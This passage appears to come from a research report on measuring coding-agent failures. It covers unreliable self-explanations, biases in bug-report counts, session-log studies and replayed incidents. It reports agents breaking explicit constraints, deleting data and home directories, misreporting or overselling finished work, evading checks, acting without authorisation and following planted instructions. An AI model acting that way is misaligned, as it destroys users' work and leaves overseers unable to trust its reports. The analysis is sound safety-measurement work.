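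When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes an answer based on the text in its prompt. That text usually includes the commands the agent ran, so the model can often describe them accurately. The prompt may also include reasoning the model wrote earlier, but it doesn't include a record of the computation that selected each command. In sessions affected by Anthropic's March bug, even the written reasoning was missing. The agent kept working "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing", and any reasons it gave for those earlier choices would have been guesses.

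Agents also accept blame for things they did not do. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which someone blamed an agent's correct work for a later problem. In one task, an infrastructure manager wrongly blamed a website's security certificate setting. The agent recognised that removing the setting would shut down secure access to the site, but removed it anyway.

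False accusations led the worst of 14 models running in Claude Code to do damage in 60.06% of runs. That figure counts damage and not confessions, which did not always occur together. Weaker models tended to confess and then break the work, while stronger ones often broke it even after finding evidence that supported it. Mao and colleagues deliberately withheld the facts that would have settled whether the accusation was true, so an agent with a complete log might do better.

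A confession is useful evidence only if guilty agents confess much more often than innocent ones. Suppose agents confess to 90% of the problems they caused and 60% of the problems they didn't cause. If the probability that an agent was guilty was 50% before it confessed, the confession raises it only to 60%.

Angry users may also have asked for the confessions they quote. Goedecke notes in *Do not yell at the language model* that Lemkin had Replit's agent write a grovelling apology letter to the company's support team after the agent deleted his database. Agents will also apologise when nothing has gone wrong. In AI Weirdness' *chatgpt will apologize for anything*, ChatGPT apologises when asked about advice it never gave, to hire a giraffe as chief executive.

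A perceptive explanation of a failure is not necessarily more accurate. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six models to guess which answer a teenager had written, then told them the correct answer and asked them to explain their reasoning. The model that described its bias most fluently was also the most biased. Guessing an author's age is very different from deleting a database, but the same caution applies to a fluent diagnosis of a coding agent's failure.

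*From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) checked claims that coding agents made while working. It found errors in 5.5% of claims about what the task required, 13.5% of claims about how the existing code worked, and 14.7% of claims about how a fix would work. An agent's account of what the user asked for may therefore be more reliable than its account of how a command went wrong.

Users sometimes complain about an agent's explanation of its failure as well as the failure itself. In the Claude Code issue *Opus 4.6 ignores document instructions, repeats failed solutions, and fabricates misleading self-diagnosis*, marlvinvu accuses the agent of inventing a false account of its mistakes.

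Labellers should keep these explanations in a separate field and use them as leads. When labelling the Mac user's deleted home directory, for example, they can record the logged command as fact but should leave the reason for it as "unknown".

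## Why report counts do not rank coding agents

The number of confirmed failures for a coding agent depends on how the agent behaves, but also on how much people use it, how often they notice a failure, whether they report it publicly and which reports the researchers keep. The agent with the fewest confirmed failures is therefore not necessarily the safest.

### The reporting equation

The expected number of reports in a study is

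R = N × q × d × r × f

| Term | Meaning | What affects it |
|---|---|---|
| N | Exposure, such as the number of sessions | The agent's popularity |
| q | Behavioural failures per session | The model, the harness, the tasks and the permissions |
| d | Share of failures that users notice | How visible the damage is |
| r | Share of noticed failures that users report publicly | Anger, publicity and private support channels |
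| f | Share of public reports that survive the study's filters | Labels, automatic closing and screening |

Someone choosing an agent wants to know q. Researchers who count reports measure R, and they can calculate q from it only if they know the other four terms.

The reporting rate is d × r, and the researchers count a share d × r × f of all failures. If users notice half of an agent's failures and report a fifth of those, and the filters keep half of the reports, the researchers count 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5% of all failures. The table applies this calculation to two invented agents.

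| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 1 million |
| Failures per 100,000 sessions | 2 | 10 |
| Total failures | 200 | 100 |
| Share counted | 5% | 5% |
| Counted reports | 10 | 5 |

A has twice as many reports, but B fails five times as often. A's larger count comes entirely from its extra sessions.

Dividing reports by sessions gives the right answer here because the researchers count the same share of both agents' failures. Suppose instead that A's users post publicly while B's users mostly write to a private support address, so the researchers count 10% of A's failures and 1% of B's. A then has 20 reports and B has one. That is 0.2 reports per 100,000 sessions for A and 0.1 for B, so A looks twice as bad even after the correction for use.

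Researchers have to infer failures from reports. Suppose they have 10 reports for A and 5 for B, and know that A had ten times as many sessions as B. If they believe only that their counts include between 2% and 10% of each agent's failures, B could fail anywhere from exactly as often as A to 25 times as often per session.

An agent that admits its mistakes will also tend to collect more reports than one that makes as many mistakes but hides them, because users notice more of its failures. The agent that deleted 48,000 live files in September 2026 told the developer straight away that it had broken something. If it had claimed success, the developer might have found the damage days later and blamed something else.

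The share of failures that users notice differs between kinds of failure, so reports can fall while failures rise. Suppose users notice 90% of deletions but only 20% of false claims about finished work. If an agent makes 100 deletions and 100 false claims, users notice 110 of the 200 failures. If an update then halves the deletions and doubles the false claims, total failures rise to 250, but users notice only 85.

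The equation leaves out false reports, such as the one from the user whose own forgotten tool was resetting their project. It also assumes that researchers have merged repeat reports of the same event. R is an expected value, so real counts will vary around it. If two agents had the same expected count, 15 reports between them would still split 10 to 5 or more unevenly about 30% of the time.

### Choosing the unit of exposure

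The companies know how many sessions their users run, but outside researchers often have to rely on indirect measures, which can give different rankings of the agents by use. The October 2025 count of GitHub traces by Robbes and colleagues put Codex first, while the 2026 JetBrains survey put Claude Code ahead of Codex, 39% to 16%. Both could be right, because they cover different dates and different kinds of use.

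Even when the same survey is used to estimate user numbers, the ranking depends on whether issues or bugs are counted. By December 2025, Claude Code's tracker had 14,804 issues and Codex's had 3,883. Dividing each count by the agent's survey percentage gives Claude Code 1.6 times as many issues per user as Codex. Zhang and colleagues kept 2,343 of the Claude Code issues and 1,192 of the Codex issues as bugs. Dividing these counts by the same percentages gives Codex 1.2 times as many bugs per user as Claude Code. Neither result is strong evidence about the agents, because the survey came later and a "user" might run one session a week or a hundred.

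Even when every number is correct, switching from failures per session to failures per command can reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A has 200 failures in 10 million sessions of five commands each, and agent B has 100 failures in 1 million sessions of 50 commands each. B fails five times as often per session, with 100 failures per million sessions to A's 20. But both agents ran 50 million commands, so B fails half as often per command, with 2 failures per million commands to A's 4.

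Whether to measure failures per task or per command depends on the question. A developer who wants a job done cares about failures per task, since an agent that needs ten times as many commands has ten times as many chances to do damage. Someone designing a permission check may care more about failures per command, because the check runs once for each command.

For scope escape, attempts are also a useful unit, since an agent may try a forbidden action several times before the harness lets one through. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 incident reports, mostly accounts of tests by developers and evaluators rather than bug reports from users. None of the reports gave the number of out-of-scope attempts before the successful one, or the number that the environment blocked. Without those numbers, a reader cannot tell an agent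 that escaped on its only attempt from one that the harness had already stopped fifty times.

### Three products in one study

The tables by product that Zhang and colleagues published show how much the filters can affect a ranking.

| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All issues | 14,804 | 7,988 | 3,883 |
| Closed issues labelled as bugs | 3,536 | 618 | 1,897 |
| Share of all issues | 23.9% | 7.7% | 48.9% |
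| Bugs kept after reading by hand | 2,343 | 329 | 1,192 |
| Share of all issues | 15.8% | 4.1% | 30.7% |

Gemini CLI has twice as many issues as Codex, but barely a quarter as many bugs in the final dataset. It would rank second among the products by number of issues and last by number of bugs studied.

Most of this reversal came from keeping only closed issues with a "bug" label, before anyone read the reports. The companies label and close issues differently, so this filter removed very different shares of their issues. Reading the remaining reports by hand removed roughly similar shares, leaving 66% for Claude Code, 53% for Gemini CLI and 63% for Codex. If Gemini CLI's issues had passed both steps at Codex's rate, the dataset would contain about 2,450 Gemini CLI bugs instead of 329, more than it has for Claude Code.

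That figure isn't a corrected count, because Gemini CLI's tracker may have contained more feature requests and questions, which the researchers were right to drop. Reading a random sample of all the issues from each tracker, whatever their label or status, would give an estimate of the share that are bugs. Zhang and colleagues wanted a broad picture of the kinds of bug in these tools, and their filters suit that purpose better than ranking.

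### Comparing shares instead of counts

Researchers who study drug side effects often lack exposure data too. One remedy is to compare the share of each drug's reports that involve a particular side effect, such as liver damage, rather than the number of those reports. The equivalent for coding agents is to compare the share of each product's reported bugs that came from the AI's behaviour.

| | Caused by AI logic and behaviour | Other causes | Total |
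|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 183 | 1,009 | 1,192 |
| Claude Code | 159 | 2,184 | 2,343 |

AI behaviour caused 15.4% of the studied Codex bugs and 6.8% of the Claude Code bugs. The usual way to compare such shares is the reporting odds ratio. For each product, the odds are the number of bugs with an AI cause divided by the number with any other cause, and the ratio divides one product's odds by the other's:

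(183 / 1,009) ÷ (159 / 2,184) = 2.5

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 3.1, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the difference.

The attraction of this measure is that exposure cancels out. Let s be the share of failures that the researchers count, and let the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for AI behaviour and everything else. The odds for one product are then

(N × q₁ × s₁) / (N × q₂ × s₂) = (q₁ × s₁) / (q₂ × s₂)

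The odds no longer depend on the number of sessions, or on anything that affects all reports about a product equally, such as a reporting form that is hard to find. But they still depend on the rate of other bugs, q₂, so a product can have high odds simply because it has few other bugs.

The Codex data include 105 bugs in which users had trouble with logging in, keys or access. Suppose OpenAI had prevented all of them and that none had an AI cause. Codex would still have 183 AI bugs but only 904 others, so its odds ratio against Claude Code would rise from 2.5 to 2.8, and Codex would look worse even though OpenAI had improved it. Conversely, Codex would match Claude Code's share of AI bugs if its users had reported another 1,505 tool defects.

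The two counted shares may also differ between products. If one company's staff label complaints about the model as bugs and another's do not, the first company's product will have a higher share of AI bugs in the dataset even if both agents behave identically.

The category is also loosely defined. It includes 80 cases across the three products in which the software misidentified a model or a subscription, and the published tables don't list them by product. If all 80 were Codex bugs that belonged under other causes, the odds ratio would fall to about 1.3.

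The products also change places depending on the category, as these shares of the bugs studied by Zhang and colleagues show.

| Category | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI logic and behaviour, as a cause | 6.8% | 13.1% | 15.4% |
| AI model and output, as a symptom | 4.8% | 8.2% | 11.1% |
| Security and data management, as a symptom | 4.6% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Security, as a bug type | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.8% |

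Which agent looks worst depends on the measure, so someone who wanted to criticise a particular company could choose a measure that supports the criticism. Codex looks worst on both measures of AI behaviour. Claude Code looks worst on security symptoms, with odds 3.5 times those of Codex, but it had the lowest share of security bugs when the researchers classified the same bugs by type. The symptom category includes 46 faults in storing credentials on the user's system, which are usually tool defects.

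A high odds ratio is still a reason to investigate. Here it would be worth rereading the 183 Codex bugs to see whether they share a mechanism, and checking whether OpenAI's staff label complaints about the model differently from Anthropic's. The ratio is not enough evidence to tell developers that Codex misbehaves two and a half times as often as Claude Code.

### Comparing tasks

More than 65% of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed occurred during bug fixing or setup. This could mean that these tasks are dangerous, or just that people often use coding agents for them.

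If bug fixing and setup made up 65% of all sessions and every kind of task were equally risky, those two tasks would produce 65% of the incidents. The ranking could even reverse once session counts were included. The study attributes 46 failures, or 8.4%, to documentation. If bug fixing and setup made up 70% of sessions and documentation only 2%, a documentation session would be about four and a half times as likely to end in a reported failure as a bug-fixing or setup session. That seems implausible, since writing documentation rarely requires deleting anything, but the reports can't rule it out.

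In their discussion of limitations, Al Hasan and Biswas say that the task figures show concentrations among reported incidents and are "not comparative risk estimates". They attribute the concentration of incidents in a few tools, such as Claude Code, to those tools' popularity and the activity in their issue trackers. Ranking the study's 13 repositories by incidents would be particularly misleading, since most of the repositories belong to models without a harness.

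### Comparing models

Ranking models requires knowing which model was running. Al Hasan and Biswas report that public issues don't record this consistently, so they did not compare versions. Zhang and colleagues title several of their tables "by model", but the columns are products. During the period they studied, Claude Code users were reporting problems with different models, including Sonnet, Opus and Haiku.

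Using only the reports that name a model would introduce another bias. Users may be more likely to mention a model when it is new. If a new model and an old one had the same number of failures, but users named the new one in 80% of the reports about it and the old one in 40%, the new model would appear to have twice as many failures.

The date of a report is a weak substitute for the model's name, because several models are available at once. The comparison would still be unfair if every report included the model's name. People may give the strongest model their hardest jobs and broader permissions, so it has more opportunities to do serious damage. Harness updates can also make a model look worse, as they did with Claude in spring 2026.

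### Comparing months

The monthly figures from Al Hasan and Biswas count category tags rather than reports. There were 47 tags in June 2025, 100 in July, 182 in August, 99 in October and 179 in December.

The fall from 182 to 99 between August and October is probably too large to be chance, even though tags from the same report aren't independent. The agents may have improved, fewer people may have used them for risky work, or users may have lost interest in filing reports. By December the count was almost back to its August level, so a lasting improvement in the agents is a poor explanation unless something else also got worse.

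News coverage may explain the rise in reports from June to July, though nobody has tested this. The story of the Replit database deletion spread widely that July, and developers who read it may have checked their own projects more closely or reported losses they would once have ignored.

User growth alone can also increase report counts. Claude Code's tracker more than doubled in size between December 2025 and March 2026. If behavioural failures remained about 3% of its issues, their number would also have more than doubled without the agent becoming less careful.

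Dividing each month's failures by all the issues filed that month would remove some of this growth. It would also bring back the problem with shares, because an outage that produced 500 login complaints would make the agent appear safer that month. A better chart would show confirmed reports, total issues and known release dates together, so readers could see whether a jump in failures coincided with a jump in all issues.

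### What medicine, aviation and road safety do with reports

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects from patients, health workers and drug companies. It kept reports about medicines in a database called FAERS until 11 March 2026, when it moved them to the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The FDA states, "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports." It also warns that the database contains duplicates and unverified information, and that a report doesn't prove that the product caused the harm.

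People must acknowledge a disclaimer before using the public dashboard. *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* (Fiscus, 2026) quotes it as saying that the data alone cannot be used to establish event rates, follow changes in those rates or compare products. Fiscus, the chief medical officer of an association of immunisation managers, still expects the dashboard to lead to more claims of vaccine injury. A public league table of coding agents with a warning underneath would probably have the same problem.

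A larger database wouldn't solve this. An FDA presentation put FAERS at about 24 million reports, compared with the 547 that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed. More reports reduce the effect of chance, but they don't show how many people took a drug without a side effect, or had one and didn't report it. An older FDA page, *FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System*, mentions two reasons why reporting varies: how long a product has been on the market and how much publicity an event has received. Both apply to coding agents, because companies update them often and journalists write about them a lot.

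The FDA collects the reports because they can still reveal dangers. *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring* (Lakhan, 2026) describes their purpose as finding possible safety signals and supporting regulators' decisions. A signal is a pattern that deserves investigation, such as several patients developing the same unusual illness after taking the same drug. After evaluating a signal, the FDA can change the drug's label, restrict its use or, rarely, remove it from the market.

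Companies can treat reports about coding agents the same way. A few credible accounts of an agent running `rm -rf ~` justify a confirmation prompt for that command, whether it happens once in a million sessions or once in ten million.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is designed to make people more willing to report dangerous situations. Pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and mechanics can submit reports, which are voluntary and confidential. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) funds the system and NASA runs it. The FAA also offers reporters limited protection from penalties. Pilots therefore have a personal incentive to report their mistakes, unlike developers who post about a deleted database.

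Even NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System can't produce failure rates. doc.surf's *Aviation Safety Reporting System* explains that NASA cautions against statistical use of its reports because people choose whether to submit them, but also says that the database gives "definitive lower-bound estimates" of how often events occur. Similarly, if the 134 reports of destructive operations by coding agents are true and describe separate events, agents carried out at least 134 destructive operations. Lower bounds can't rank two products, though. If product A failed at least 10 times and product B at least 5 times, B may still have failed more often.

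The condition "if they are true" also matters, because NASA's *ASRS Database Online* says that NASA does not verify the reports. It recommends using the written accounts for policy, training and research on human error. Bug reports about agents have similar uses, since one detailed account of a script following links out of a folder can show engineers what to test.

ASRS also filters reports heavily. The FAA's *Business Rules* state that fewer than 20% of submitted reports enter the database, and those entries cover an unknown fraction of the events. According to the aviation safety article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, people often treat the database as a statistically valid dataset, which it is not.

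NASA also tried to measure rates directly by asking pilots in a survey how many safety events they had experienced and how much they had flown. The National Academies found that a significant proportion of the answers to both questions were implausible. Asking developers to recall their failures and sessions could have the same problem, because a failure rate depends on accurate counts of both.

Compulsory reporting doesn't remove the problem either. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires named companies to report certain crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance. When it first released the data, it warned that it had not adjusted them for the number of vehicles or the miles driven, and that they "cannot be used to compare the safety of manufacturers against one another."

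A company has to report a crash only if it knows about it. NHTSA explains in a summary of the driver-assistance data that some cars can send crash data to the manufacturer automatically, while others have limited ability to record it. The maker of a less connected car may not hear of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A manufacturer with better sensors can therefore report more crashes, just as a company that searches its agents' logs can disclose more failures.

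Crash reports can support good research without a crash rate. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) sorts 1,493 crashes of self-driving cars by what the vehicle was doing beforehand and how the crash happened. Engineers can use these categories to decide which situations to study, much as they can use a codebook of agent failures to decide which commands to guard.

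Researchers can do more with incident reports once they have exposure data, which measures how much each product is used. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used NHTSA's crash reports in a study comparing self-driving cars with human drivers, and then asked NHTSA to require standardised reporting of miles travelled. Coding agent companies could provide equivalent data by publishing the number of sessions and commands each month, broken down by product version and permission mode.

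### When a comparison is defensible

A comparison of failure rates between two coding agents needs at least the following:

1. The researchers use the same definition of failure, the same filters and the same codebook for both agents. Ideally, the labellers don't know which product a report is about.
2. They know the exposure for each agent, in the same unit and over the same dates.
3. They compare similar work, with similar permissions and access to similar data, or adjust for the differences.
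4. They have evidence about the share of each agent's failures that they count, or can at least limit how far the two shares could differ.
5. They have enough reports for the difference to stand out from chance.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet with public reports alone, because failures that nobody noticed or reported are missing from the data. Researchers can still calculate how large a difference in reporting would overturn their result. In the earlier invented example, agent B has five times as many counted reports per session as agent A. For the two agents to have the same failure rate, B's failures would have to be five times as likely as A's to become counted reports. If the researchers could show that these likelihoods differed by at most a factor of two in either direction, B's failure rate would still be between 2.5 and 10 times A's.

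Chance widens that range. With only 10 reports for A and 5 for B, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 15. Allowing for a twofold difference in reporting stretches this to between 0.9 and 29, so the agents could be equally safe. With 100 reports for A and 50 for B over the same numbers of sessions, the combined range would be about 1.8 to 14, and it would be reasonable to claim that B fails more often.

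Comparing a product with itself before and after a change is often easier than comparing different products. Suppose reports of deleted home directories almost disappear after a company adds a confirmation prompt, while reports of other deletions continue at the usual pace. A drop in use or in users' willingness to report would probably have reduced both kinds of report, so the prompt is a good explanation, provided that the tracker's rules stayed the same and users didn't switch to a different kind of work. This result would support keeping the prompt, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was safer than its competitors.

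## Checking reports against session logs and replayed incidents

A session log records what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the user responded, even when nothing went wrong. Researchers who count the failures in a set of logs know how many sessions they searched, so they can calculate a failure rate without guessing how many users filed a report. Logs usually include the prompt, which labellers need to judge whether an agent exceeded its task. Companies keep most logs private, but some developers publish theirs alongside their code.

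### Failures in published sessions

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. Of these, 14,789 came from public projects that use SpecStory, a tool that saves an agent's chats as files in the project folder. The other 5,785 came from the dataset in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which is collected from developers who have installed Entire. This tool logs each session and links it to the code the developer then commits. About 59% of all the sessions took place in a code editor such as Cursor, and the rest at the command line, mostly in Claude Code.

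Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns that showed up when the developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. This category is broader than behavioural failure because it includes buggy code and reasonable misreadings of a vague request. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model checked each episode against its evidence and kept 16,118 (53.9%).

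In about 42% of the rejected episodes, the model had mostly flagged things the developer had not complained about. The other 58% depended on information outside the log, such as whether the agent had made an edit that the chat didn't show. When the researchers removed the list of reasons for rejection from the second pass's prompt, the share of episodes it kept in a test rose from 56% to 74%. They read 30 of the newly accepted episodes and found that 27 were false positives.

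Two people then reviewed 200 of the accepted episodes and judged 93% to be genuine, which implies that about 1,100 of the 16,118 are not genuine. Reviewers also read 30 whole sessions to look for episodes the model had missed. They rated its coverage 1.77 out of 2 on average, where 2 meant it had found every valid episode.

The table shows what went wrong, as a percentage of episodes. An episode can have more than one label.

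| What the agent did | All | Editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33 | 32.26 | 49.49 |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95 | 28.39 | 24.31 |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58 | 20.36 | 26.66 |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82 | 22.89 | 8.49 |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56 | 12.78 | 9.30 |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20 | 11.50 | 7.80 |
| Ran malformed commands | 2.87 | 2.09 | 4.32 |

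In one case of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent said all ten tasks were done, but the developer immediately got an error because a database column was missing.

The label for breaking an explicit constraint is applied more loosely than its name suggests. One developer wanted to let people log in without passwords, and the agent changed the login service's configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data. GPT-5.4 labelled this as breaking an explicit constraint, but it describes only a constraint that the agent should have inferred once the data loss was visible. If the label covered only stated limits, the first deletion would count as going beyond the task instead.

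### How much damage the episodes did

According to Tang and colleagues, 90.50% of the episodes led only to extra work for the developer or a loss of trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) did damage that was hard to reverse. Most of these 11 involved an agent acting without authorisation, for example by publishing a release without confirmation or rewriting a project's Git history and deleting uncommitted work.

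These severity labels are the least reliable part of the study. On a random sample of 100 episodes, GPT-5.4 chose the same severity as the human experts 64% of the time. The experts had agreed with each other on 71% of the episodes before they settled their differences.

If the sample resembled the full set, GPT-5.4 put about 90 of the 100 episodes in the "effort or trust" group. It disagreed with the experts on 36, so at least 26 of those disagreements must have been about episodes in that group. The experts would therefore have put at most about 74% of the episodes there. They may have seen damage that the model missed, or thought the log didn't contain enough evidence to judge.

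The count of 11 is even less certain. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, they reported only that hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2% of episodes, and 2% of 16,118 would be about 320.

Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 9.33% of episodes, and 91.49% of those resolutions came after the developer pushed back. They conclude that safety depends on developers' oversight. The 91.49% figure, however, follows largely from how the study defines an episode. An agent that fixed its mistake before anyone objected would usually not have produced an episode, so the figure can't show how often agents correct themselves.

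### Editors, command lines and changes over time

Editor sessions had 13.2 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 5.1 at the command line. The editor rate is 2.6 times as high by this measure, but command-line sessions tend to be longer. The published percentages imply about 10,400 episodes in editors and 5,700 at the command line, or 0.85 and 0.68 per session. Per session, the editor rate is only about 25% higher.

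When command-line agents damaged a system, the damage affected outside services in 7.8% of episodes, compared with 1.6% for agents in editors. Tang and colleagues attribute this to the wider range of jobs that people give command-line agents, such as deploying websites. But they warn that the two groups used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the interface.

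The overall rate fell by about 0.8 episodes per 100 messages each month between February 2025 and April 2026. Broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes, but they may still have become less frequent because the overall rate fell.

The growing share of broken constraints is better supported than the rise in misreporting, because it was statistically significant in editor and command-line sessions separately. The rise in misreporting was not significant in either group alone, so some of it may reflect the growing share of command-line sessions.

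### Comparing the logs with the trackers

The closest tracker study is the one by Al Hasan and Biswas.

| | Tracker reports | Session logs |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | 547 confirmed reports | 16,118 episodes |
| Broken instructions or constraints | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| False reports of work | 16% to 35% | 22.6% |
| Severity | 59.6% high or critical | 8.5% damaged a system |

Broken instructions are the largest category in both studies, with almost the same share. The two results are less independent than they seem, because both methods depend on a user objecting, and people are more likely to object when they gave a clear instruction and can point to it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their data captures broken constraints more fully than small coding errors, which developers often fix without comment. Together, the studies are good evidence that users complain most often about disobedience,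 but weaker evidence that it is the most common failure.

The severity results differ sharply, partly because the scales measure different things. Al Hasan and Biswas rated an invented commit history as high severity, but Tang and colleagues would probably have recorded it as a loss of trust. Their filter also dropped issues without operational impact, which removed many minor failures.

Users choose which failures to report, which could explain much of the remaining difference. A developer who has lost a database has far more reason to open an issue than one who had to repeat an instruction. If the two scales matched, failures that damaged a system would need to be about 16 times as likely as other failures to end up among the confirmed reports, which seems plausible.

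### What is missing from the logs

The published logs also have a selection problem. Entire uploads a session only with a commit, so a user who gives up and discards the agent's work leaves no log. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of their sessions, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. They estimate that it would be 58.6 if unlogged, abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and scored zero.

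Beginners may account for many of the failures missing from public bug reports. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of those by apparent novices failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% of those by everyone else.

The worst deletions may be missing too. SpecStory keeps its files inside the project folder, so an agent that wiped the folder would probably wipe the log as well. Developers might also not want to publish a session in which an agent exposed a password. Companies' private projects are absent altogether, and they often involve the live systems where mistakes do the most harm.

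A single contributor can also have a large influence on the data. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire's own repository. Between April and September 2026, the dataset grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Over the same period, the share of agent-written code that developers kept rose from 44% to 59%. The agents may have improved, but new users and different agents could also explain the increase.

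Session logs may show failures that a count based on complaints misses because the user never noticed them. Researchers can look for these failures by having a model compare the agent's claims with the commands it ran. Baumann and colleagues cite Transluce's analysis of their sessions, which found severe cases of agents evading a check on their work in 1.9% of sessions and severe overselling of success in 1.8%.

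What researchers count can matter more than which data they use. In the September version of SWE-chat, which has almost 18,000 sessions, users interrupted Claude Code or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts. The figure was about 46% in the first release. Tang and colleagues took most of their command-line sessions from that release but found only 5.1 episodes per 100 messages. They required stronger evidence and grouped related complaints into one episode, while Baumann and colleagues also counted a user supplying a missing detail. Neither figure is wrong, but quoting either as "the failure rate" would be misleading.

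### Usage figures from the companies

The companies' own records cover private projects too. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of GitHub Copilot's records from the first week of June 2026, covering 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users in the United States. The agents made 775 million tool calls, which are requests to do things such as read a file or run a command.

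The median session had 13 tool calls, but the mean was about 44 because a few sessions were very long. A failure rate per session would therefore combine quick questions with hours of autonomous work. The records leave out prompts and the details of each tool call to protect privacy, so they can show that an agent used the terminal but not whether it ran a test or deleted a folder. They measure how much the agents were used but don't include a count of behavioural failures.

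Users may publicly report only a small fraction of failures. Tang and colleagues found 11 episodes of hard-to-reverse damage, or about one per 1,900 sessions. At that rate, the Copilot sample would contain about 7,200 such episodes in a single week. The real number could be much lower, because the two groups of users differ and the count of 11 is uncertain. But even a tenth of 7,200 would exceed the 547 failures of every kind that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed.

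Anthropic's data on 400,000 sessions helps compare how often different tasks lead to reported failures. Al Hasan and Biswas found that more than 65% of reported failures occurred during bug fixing or setup and configuration. In Anthropic's data, fixing broken code made up 26% of sessions, and operating software, which includes deployment and configuration, made up 17%. If those categories match, 43% of sessions produced more than 65% of the reported failures, and these sessions were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lead to a report. This supports the idea that these tasks are riskier, although the two datasets differ in dates and definitions, and Anthropic left out sessions that ran without a user present.

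Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. That could account for much of the growth in the tool's issue tracker that winter. The paper also reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users who had completed 750 sessions.

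In the same study, Claude classified nearly a million tool calls by agents of all kinds. It judged that 0.8% were irreversible and that 73% had some human involvement. Irreversible actions include ones the user asked for, such as sending an email, so the 0.8% is not a failure rate.

OpenAI comes closer to publishing both the number of failures and the number of sessions in which they could have occurred. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of coding sessions by its internal agents over five months, and that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of serious failures the monitor would have caught. OpenAI's staff may also work more carefully and keep better backups than most customers, so the result may not hold for those customers.

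### Rebuilding incidents as tests

Researchers can avoid many of these problems by recreating an incident and testing how different models behave in it. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, built a system called ROGUE-AI for this purpose. They started with 253 reported incidents involving AI agents of all kinds and checked each against the most detailed source they could find. They corrected 76 of the records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name.

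The 199 incidents kept were ones in which the agent's own choice had caused the harm. Of these, 72 caused harm in the wild, 89 were demonstrations by researchers, 28 came from companies' evaluations and 10 were attack campaigns. Coding agents were involved in 67 of the 199.

Counting staged incidents together with those in the wild would give a misleading picture of the causes. Following instructions planted by an attacker was the most common cause overall, with 82 incidents, but researchers had staged most of them. Only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild involved planted instructions, and 62 had no attacker. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, in 32 cases (44%). Al Hasan and Biswas recorded data loss in 31% of their tracker reports, so the public catalogue appears even more weighted towards dramatic losses than those reports.

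Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the incidents in 108 versions. Their version of the Replit database deletion works as follows:

1. The agent receives a copy of a software project that is under a code freeze. A user asks it to repair a search function in a demo application.
2. The project's tests use the same database as the live site, and running them erases 1,206 live records.
3. In a second copy, called the control, the tests use a temporary database. Everything else is the same.
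4. After each session, a program checks whether the live records survived.

The five models tested erased the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. This difference is strong evidence that the shared database caused the losses in this test. No bug report could have established that cause.

### How faithful the rebuilds are

Even a test that isolates a cause perfectly can differ from the original event. In the Replit test, an agent can destroy the data by running ordinary software tests without realising that they touch the live site. This shows that a shared database is dangerous, but not whether Replit's agent, which claimed to have panicked, knew what it was deleting.

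To keep the tests close to the reports, Wang and colleagues tied each element of a test to a sentence in its source and filled gaps with neutral details. One model built each test, and a model from a different company reviewed it for unrealistic steps. Even so, seven of the tests that produced harm had no control that differed only in the hazard.

GPT-5.6-sol rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the existing tests, to check how much the results depended on who built the tests. Harm occurred at a similar rate, in 11 of 30 sessions with the new tests and 11 of 33 with the old ones. But only 6 of the 11 incidents had the same result in both sets, recurring in both or in neither. The average across many tests is therefore more trustworthy than the result for one incident.

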